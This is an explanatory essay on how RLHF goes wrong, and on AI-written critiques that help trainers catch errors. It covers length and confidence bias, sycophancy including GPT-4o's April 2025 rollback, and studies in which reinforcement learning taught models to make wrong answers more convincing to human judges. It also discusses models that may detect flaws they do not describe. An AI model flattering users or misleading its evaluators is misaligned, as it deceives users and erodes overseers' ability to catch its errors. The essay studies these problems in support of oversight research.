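Length is the easiest of these biases to measure. It accounted for part of people's preference for the trained summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project. Gao and colleagues reported in a footnote, without giving figures, that optimised policies in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

Trainers can have good reasons for preferring longer answers. A beats C on the Moon question because a longer answer has room for both an explanation and a way to check it. But if the reward model has learned to reward length itself, the policy can get a higher reward just by adding words, which is much easier than adding explanation.

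Training on comparisons does not have to make a model long-winded, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs or fewer, more often than GPT-3 did. Trainers could easily see whether an answer had broken such a limit, but when a prompt sets no limit, they have to judge the right length themselves.

### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone changes how many mistakes people notice. The researchers had language models write more and less assertive answers, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared those marks with their own more careful ones. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors in the assertive answers. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive than the improvement in quality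 would justify.

A confident tone can keep a trainer from noticing an error, which is a different problem from the trainer simply liking confidence. A trainer who likes the tone could be told to ignore it, but one who missed an error because of it would sincerely report having judged only the facts.

Reward models can pass overconfidence on to the models trained with them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) treats overconfidence after RLHF as a fault in the reward, and changes the reward so that a response does not score higher just for expressing high confidence.

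GPT-4's worse calibration does not necessarily have the same explanation, because OpenAI's test looked at the probabilities the model gave to four options, while Hosking and colleagues looked at wording. A model could write cautiously and still put nearly all its probability on one option.

Reinforcement learning can also produce that result without a biased judge. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another, and gets one point for a correct answer. Choosing the likelier answer every time scores 0.7 points on average, while choosing it 70% of the time scores only 0.58. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing the likelier answer towards 100%, although that answer still has a 70% chance of being right.

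*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers trained copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same benchmark questions using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the model more accurate, but did not fix the underlying fault. This training used no human comparisons, so trainers' preference for confident answers was not involved. How much of GPT-4's lost calibration came from its trainers' judgements remains unknown.

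### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it. They dropped correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated the user's mistakes.

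The researchers then looked for a cause in comparisons Anthropic had collected. Other things being equal, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. They also had people and reward models compare answers about common misconceptions, and both sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception to one that corrected it.

Trainers usually read other people's prompts, so they have no personal reason to enjoy flattery in the answers. But they may share the user's false belief or mistake agreement for politeness. A trainer who had always believed that air magnifies the Moon would see answer D, which repeats that belief, as accurate rather than sycophantic.

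In the same study, truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. When the correct answer explained why the user was mistaken, people usually preferred it to the sycophantic one, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Correct answers that merely contradicted the user did much worse. So trainers do reward the truth when they can recognise it, or when the answer helps them to, which fits GPT-4's large improvement on TruthfulQA after RLHF. InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3 on tasks that supplied the source text.

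Comparisons also don't account for all of the sycophancy in chat models. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. But in 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that larger versions of the company's PaLM models agreed more with users' opinions, and that training the models to follow instructions increased the effect. A model can learn from ordinary text that people in conversation tend to agree with each other, and RLHF may then strengthen that tendency.

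In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia of Harvard University analysed mathematically how RLHF amplifies biases in the comparisons, and derived a correction that lowers the reward for unwarranted agreement. By then the problem had outlasted GPT-4. In *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests models on plausible but false mathematical claims, the best model went along with the claim 29% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

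The best-known case of sycophancy in the GPT-4 series came from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. Over the next few days, users found that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trained its updates to GPT-4o with several rewards at once, for answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that followed the Model Spec, and that users liked. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

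Unlike a trainer comparing answers, a user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer with no alternative beside it, follows no guidelines, and is judging a reply to their own question, often about their own plans or feelings. The ratings come only from users who choose to press a button. Users do know what they wanted, while trainers have to guess, and OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users are badly placed to mark down an answer for flattering them.

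OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what that signal was. If the signal was based on trainers' comparisons, as much of the GPT-4 series' training was, trainers' judgements were in this case restraining the sycophancy that users' judgements encouraged.

A modest change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse a model's habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the primary signal but 0.4 higher on the thumbs data. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.16 lower overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.05 higher. For a starting model that flatters in 30% of its answers, and a β of 0.05, the best policy would flatter about 2% of the time with the 80% weighting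 and 54% with equal weights.

OpenAI gave the thumbs data as an example of a change that "may have played a part", and called its account an early assessment. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, without singling out the new reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) said more strongly that immediate thumbs-up signals had been given too much influence. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the effect that data caused.

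### How the update passed its tests

The new model's results on OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process.

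OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. The test could hardly have caught the model's flattery, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

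The warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model at length and said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against good test results and favourable reactions from users, and released the update. It later said that this had been the wrong decision.

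By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and The Decoder reported on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is only an expert's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce small updates and their known limitations.

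Those measures deal mainly with catching a bad model before release. For training, OpenAI said it would explicitly steer models away from sycophancy and change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say how it would measure this. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a click seconds after reading an answer, though it still reflects what users like.

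## Why mistakes become harder to spot as answers improve

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in so many answers. A wrong date in a long report or a bug in the middle of a program is much harder to spot, and trainers can only mark down the mistakes they notice.

OpenAI expected comparisons to get harder for trainers because ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate. In June 2024 the company called this "a fundamental limitation of RLHF" and warned that the problem could make models increasingly difficult to align once they know more than anyone who could give them feedback.

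The research paper behind that announcement, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), went further, concluding that language models had already passed the point at which typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. It cited the models' performance on PhD-level science questions, which shows how much the models know but doesn't measure how much trainers miss.

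### Why trainers miss errors

Part of the difficulty would arise even if the trainers and tasks never changed, because training tends to remove the mistakes that trainers catch and leave the ones they miss. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 obvious mistakes and 5 subtle ones, and trainers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 19 of the 25 on average, or 76%. If a later model's 100 answers contain only 2 obvious mistakes but still contain 5 subtle ones, the same trainers catch an average of 2.8 of the 7, or 40%.

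As mistakes become rarer, trainers also have less reason to look for them. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty answers will be tempted to skim the next one. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses scientists who delegate work to AI agents, argues that errors are most likely to slip in when a tired or trusting researcher approves plausible work after a glance.

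A trainer who lacks expertise in a subject can read a false sentence with full attention and still not know that it is false. Extra time helps only if the trainer suspects an error and knows where to check.

Longer answers contain more claims to check. A trainer with time to check ten claims can check every claim in a ten-claim answer but only a quarter of those in a forty-claim answer. Some errors can only be found by comparing two passages, as when a contract defines a term on its first page and uses it differently on its ninth. An answer with ten claims has 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and one with forty has 780. OpenAI acknowledged that its 2024 work dealt with errors a reviewer can point to in one place and left errors spread across an answer for later.

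Even a short answer can be slow to check. A trainer may have to read a court judgment to find out whether it supports the point a chatbot cites it for. Checking whether a program can handle a million users may require a test the trainer can't set up.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate chatbots' answers, found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could mask factual errors. The study covered a limited set of prompts, but its finding fits the evidence that a confident tone makes people notice fewer mistakes. Judging answers by these features may once have worked reasonably well, because a weak model's wrong answers were often badly written, but it stops working when wrong answers are as well written as right ones.

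A developer can pay for more time to deal with long answers and slow checks. For missing expertise it has to find different people.

### What experienced reviewers missed

McAleese and colleagues measured how well trainers find errors by testing them on code with bugs in known places. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the researchers asked the contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code.

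The reviewers came from the pool of people OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review an answer and write down its problems. Although they could run the code and consult reference manuals, they missed many of the inserted bugs, and the AI models that reviewed the same code caught substantially more.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews to find out why. They thought the most important reason was that the contractors wrote short reviews with few comments. They ranked missing knowledge second, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and the difficulty of finding some of the bugs third. This order is their impression, since they ran no experiment to separate the three causes.

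Reviewers could decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. Yet the researchers could see that some reviewers lacked the knowledge they needed. An instruction to skip unfamiliar subjects, like the one OpenAI gave InstructGPT's trainers, therefore offers limited protection. People may not realise they don't know enough, or may not want to turn down paid work.

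The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the bugs earlier trainers had caught in ChatGPT's code, so the results probably exaggerate how often trainers miss a typical bug. But this comparison is biased towards easy bugs because it excludes the ones nobody found, whose difficulty is unknown.

Other features of the experiment also made the reviewers' job easier. The code was usually short and never spanned several files. The reviewers also knew that their task was to find faults, whereas a trainer comparing answers must also weigh tone, clarity and usefulness, probably in less than 50 minutes.

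The contractors also rated critiques of the code, and how often they agreed suggests that finding a bug is the hard part. When the researchers described the bug to them, they agreed relatively well on whether a critique had mentioned it. Without a description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

### Checking "flawless" answers again

McAleese and colleagues also used an AI critic to look for problems in ChatGPT's training data. The critic checked a large set of answers that one trainer had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with programming. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially.

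For comparison, when a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, not of all the "flawless" answers. If the critic flagged half of them, contractors would have downgraded 12% of the total, and if it flagged a tenth, 2.4%. The two percentages also differ both because the critic had picked out answers that looked suspect and because its critiques showed the contractors what to look for. Some downgrades may also have been mistakes, because the critic sometimes reported problems that did not exist and a contractor could have accepted them.

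More than 6% of the "flawless" answers could have had serious faults, because a second contractor can only downgrade an answer for a fault they notice. If they notice 60% of the serious faults and never downgrade a sound answer, a downgrade rate of 6% means that 10% of the answers had serious faults. If they notice only 20%, then 30% of the answers did. The lower detection rate is quite plausible here, because one trainer had already missed each of these faults.

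### When a polished wrong answer wins

A missed error does more than add noise when the wrong answer is also the more attractive one. Suppose a trainer compares a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. With probability d, the trainer sees the error and chooses the correct answer. Trainers who don't see it judge by everything else, and only 30% of them choose the correct answer. Its overall chance of winning is

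d + 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.7d.

If 60% of trainers see the error, the correct answer wins 72% of the judgements. If only 20% see it, the correct answer wins 44%, so the polished wrong answer usually wins. The two answers win equally often when about 29% of trainers see the error.

Asking more trainers and taking the majority vote makes the label better only if each trainer is right more than half the time. If they are right less often than that, adding trainers makes the label worse.

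| Trainers voting on the pair | Chance that the majority is right, d = 0.6 | Chance that the majority is right, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 44% |
| 3 | 81% | 41% |
| 11 | 94% | 34% |
| 101 | more than 99.9% | 11% |

When each of 101 trainers has a 20% chance of spotting the mistake (d = 0.2), the majority picks the wrong answer 89% of the time. This happens even though every trainer in the example prefers the correct answer whenever they notice the mistake.

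A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on many such pairs would score the correct answer about 0.94 higher than the wrong one when d is 0.6, but about 0.24 lower when d is 0.2. If a model started out writing each answer half the time and β were 0.05, the best policy when d is 0.2 would write the correct answer less than 1% of the time.

The share of trainers who must see an error for the correct answer to win depends on how attractive the wrong answer is. If 40% of the trainers who miss the error still choose the correct answer, about 17% of all trainers have to see it. If only 10% of those who miss it choose correctly, about 44% have to see it. Developers therefore need closer scrutiny from trainers when wrong answers are better presented, even if the errors are no harder to find.

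A developer could easily overlook a change like this. If pairs with a hidden error make up 2% of the data, a fall in d from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the share of correct labels by only about half a percentage point. The extra wrong labels would be concentrated in the small group of questions where the trainers most needed help.

### More approval without more correct answers

The example assumes a model can gain approval by making its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens during training. The researchers measured how often two small models answered correctly, and how often people judged the models' answers to be correct, before and after reinforcement learning.

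The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

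The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests for it. In both tasks, the researchers paid participants more for correct verdicts.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They had found in a pilot study that people checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

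| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that draws on these results, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on the Chatbot Arena reward. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged the trained model's outputs more than half the time.

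People put at least as much work into judging the models after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models did become more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

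In the experiment, participants judged whether a single output was correct, while RLHF trainers usually compare several. A second answer that argued the opposite might have alerted participants to a weakness in the first. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of feedback might be less prone to the effect.

### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that they usually lacked the information needed to answer. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. Under these conditions, the model can't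 learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can reward little besides more persuasive arguments.

In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It had apparently stopped working out the answer and focused on the argument instead.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before it answered. This time, accuracy and reward rose together during training. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

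They attributed the original effect entirely to the missing text, but another of their tests does not fully support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore also have mattered, and they did not have the computing time to find out which.

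*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that many developers without a leading laboratory's computing power also have to cut long texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to represent human judges who have no time to check a long source. The critics objected that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as a standard procedure.

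This dispute makes the experiment poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, because a competent developer would give both models the information they need. The experiment is still good evidence that people short of time approve more wrong answers when training has made those answers more convincing. The people in the study had access to the whole passage, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study that involved people.

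The programming result is also less affected. About a third of the problems were too long for the model's input limit, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there. They also agreed that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and considered the risk plausible for future models.

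### Is checking easier than producing?

Developers adopted comparisons partly because they expected judging to be easier than doing, and there is a good case that it often is. McAleese and colleagues accepted at the start of the same paper that this is usually so. Researchers call the difference the generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, including a computational gap, where finding a solution takes far more work than testing one, and an aesthetic gap, where people recognise great art they could never produce.

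Checking an answer sometimes takes less computation than finding it. Solving a Sudoku, for example, can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found a similar gap between finding and checking when AI models answered questions that required searching the web. If a question asks for a video game that meets several conditions, finding the game may take many searches, while checking a proposed game takes only a few. The gap grew as the questions became harder. But the researchers noted that some other tasks take almost as much effort to check as to solve.

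Mathematics gives more limited support. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to very difficult problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But if a model had approved every step without reading it, the two shares would have been equal. The result shows that the models checked better than that, but it doesn't show that they could reliably find the errors, and the checkers were not people.

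*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* takes the opposite view for code. It argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it. It also argues that this burden grows as tasks become more complex. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and a 200-line script that fails as soon as someone runs it is quick to reject.

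The two views are compatible if the difference between them comes from what counts as a correct answer. A Sudoku grid or the name of a video game has to meet a few conditions known in advance. A script, a diagnosis or a legal opinion has to be right throughout, and nobody can list beforehand everything that could be wrong with it. A trainer who finds one error has shown that such an answer is faulty, but finding none doesn't show that it is correct.

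Another advantage of comparisons is that the trainer only has to decide which answer is better. If two answers agree on eighteen claims and disagree on two, the trainer can settle the ranking by checking those two. The disagreement also shows the trainer what to check. A trainer who knows nothing about optics, but reads in one answer that air magnifies the Moon and in another that a photograph shows no change in its size, has a good reason to look up a photograph.

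Comparing answers helps trainers spot mistakes when at least one answer is right and the difference is easy to see. If one answer leaves out a serious exception and the other mentions it only in a subordinate clause, the trainer may not notice the difference.

McAleese and colleagues ran a small test with problems from programming competitions. They showed contractors two programs, only one of which passed all the official tests, and gave them 20 minutes to identify it. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and the researchers found pairs that people struggled to tell apart. So even experienced reviewers can get a comparison wrong when it has one clearly right answer.

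The contractors in this test couldn't run the code, though running it would have exposed many failures. The researchers also had to sample many programs to find correct solutions to problems this hard, so the pairs were not typical of ChatGPT's answers at the time. The researchers expected such pairs to become easier to collect as models improved.

Even when an answer is easier to check than to write, the total amount of checking can become a problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that a better model can produce many more plausible scientific papers with little extra effort, while people still have to verify each one separately. Similarly, a developer that wants comparisons of long reports can generate a thousand more reports overnight, but trainers need as long as before to read each one.

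### Review times and longer tasks

The length of the tasks that models attempt has grown much faster than the time a trainer could reasonably spend on a comparison. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

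*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. GPT-5's was about three hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about twelve. A reviewer who spent 50 minutes on a four-minute task had more than twelve times as long as an expert would need to do it. On a twelve-hour task, 50 minutes is about 7% of the expert's time, and the 15 minutes that one of Google's raters described is about 2%.

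The recent horizons are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its set has too few tasks that long. METR (2026) also estimated in March that correcting possible errors in its task lengths could lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. But even five hours, the low end of the interval, is six times as long as the 50-minute review.

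The horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus stressed that the 16-hour figure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied only to software and only to a 50% success rate. Users need a much higher success rate than that, but reviewers most need to check the work of a model that fails half the time.

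Ordinary work may be harder for models than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their own companies to calculate the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. If Naam's figures are closer to the truth, a careful 50-minute review can still cover most of what models do reliably.

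The most important caveat for RLHF is that a computer can score all of METR's tasks automatically, which is partly why Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic. A developer doesn't need trainers to decide whether the model succeeded on such tasks, however long they would take a person. Trainers are most needed for work that can't be scored automatically, such as a market analysis or a treatment plan. METR's horizons do not measure how well models do that work, or how long a person would take to check it.

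## Giving trainers AI-written critiques

A trainer who lacks the time or knowledge to find an error may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. OpenAI has therefore trained models to write critiques, which list the problems in an answer, for trainers to read before judging it.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried giving labellers AI-written critiques of summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a model to imitate human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning. They asked labellers to find as many problems as they could in each summary. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

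Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more problems. On summaries the model had written, they found something wrong 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labellers working alone. They also rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

The extra problems could have been false alarms that labellers accepted too readily. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with AI-written critiques. The summaries' writers also judged the labellers' own critiques, and considered 71% of those written with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those written without it.

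A gain of that size could change which answer wins a comparison. In the earlier example, a plain correct answer beats a polished wrong one with probability 0.3 + 0.7d, where d is the chance that the trainer sees the error. Raising d from 0.27 to 0.45 increases the correct answer's share of the judgements from 49% to about 62%. This calculation applies detection rates from one task to an invented one, so it only illustrates the possible gain.

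The task was easy, however. Labellers needed at most about ten minutes per summary, and most of the additional problems were minor, usually omissions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) says that such summaries, like the school mathematics problems in other studies, are arguably unrepresentative of the difficult work that people will need help overseeing.

### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques included all the flaws it could detect.

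Researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious the criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the milder valid criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model detected something its critiques did not convey.

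For summaries, the first method picked better answers than critiques did, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. Critiques did better for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading questions. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the model might have learned to associate a particular labeller's writing style with weak summaries, which would help it predict a flaw without being able to name one. The gap on summaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique.

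McAleese and colleagues later found the reverse in code. They trained classifiers to detect inserted bugs. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that such a classifier does not measure everything a model knows.

### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model for reviewing code, in 2024. They trained it with the same kind of RLHF as ChatGPT, including a reward model and PPO, except that contractors rated critiques instead of answers.

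Contractors had inserted bugs into most of the code to be critiqued. After inserting and describing a bug, each contractor rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems. They also scored its concision and its overall quality relative to the others.

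Knowing about a bug in advance makes this much easier, as an example published with the research shows. A user asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with the characters "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged this as insecure. A file in a neighbouring folder called /safedir_old would pass the check, as would a link inside /safedir to a file elsewhere.

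A contractor who already knows about the weakness only has to look for it in each critique. Otherwise, the contractor has to work out whether the criticism is right, and may prefer a critique that reads well but misses the weakness. The weakness here was ChatGPT's own mistake, but a contractor who inserts a bug also knows what a good critique should contain.

The example also shows that even a correct critique can need a lot of checking. CriticGPT's suggested fix was to compare the folders in the two paths with a standard Python function. This would exclude /safedir_old, but a link could still get past it unless the code also works out where links lead. In a longer version of the example, CriticGPT's critique included a warning that opening the file only for reading might create "unintended vulnerabilities", although the user had not asked for any other kind of access. McAleese and colleagues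 acknowledged that the critique overstated the less important problems.

When OpenAI researchers left code with inserted bugs out of the training data, the resulting critic models did much worse on tests scored by GPT-4. The researchers suspected that contractors disagreed too often about critiques of unaltered code, which made the reward model less accurate.

Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. On ordinary ChatGPT mistakes, the version trained only with reinforcement learning could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, although it made fewer false claims. It was also trained with less computing power, which may have contributed to the difference in comprehensiveness.

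### Searching for longer critiques

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to raise false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search that runs after training.

CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search makes the model start a quotation, so that it has to comment on something. It then proceeds as follows:

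1. The model writes four versions of the first comment.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The model starts another quotation in each and continues it in four ways, giving eight longer critiques.
4. The search repeats the last two steps until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, for a total of 28. The search returns the critique with the highest value of

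reward score + w × number of quotations,

where w is a number that the developer sets. Suppose a critique with two quotations has a reward score of 1.2, and one with five has a score of 0.6. With w at 0.1 the totals are 1.4 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins. With w at 0.3 they are 1.8 and 2.1, so the longer one wins.

A developer can therefore make the critic more cautious or more thorough without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for trainers. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of comparisons and train a separate model for each setting.

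### How CriticGPT compared with people

The researchers tested CriticGPT on code with inserted bugs and on code with natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier trainer had caught. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and never rated their own. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors did, and for these bugs the contractors comparing critiques preferred the models' to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

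Natural bugs produced smaller differences:

| Critiques compared on natural bugs | Preference for the first | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and an unaided person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT and an unaided person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Two of these results round to 63%, so the paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement correctly give the same number for different comparisons. In the abstract, 63% is how often people preferred the model's critiques to human ones, while in the announcement it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. The intervals are at the 69% level, so the usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

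The natural bugs are the fairer test of how well CriticGPT handles ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes, because it was trained mainly on inserted bugs. But the set contains only bugs that a person had already found, so 63% could understate CriticGPT's advantage on ordinary mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues also compared models of several sizes and extended the trend. They estimated that without CriticGPT's special training, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did when run without the search. They called the calculation naive. It also applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on, so it doesn't show that the training was equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute for code review in general.

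### People and critics together

To test people working with CriticGPT, the researchers pre-filled each contractor's review with the model's comments. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing trivial or invented complaints. CriticGPT alone made many more of these than people working alone, and the two together fell in between. For the same number of false claims, their joint reviews covered more real problems than CriticGPT's own did at any setting.

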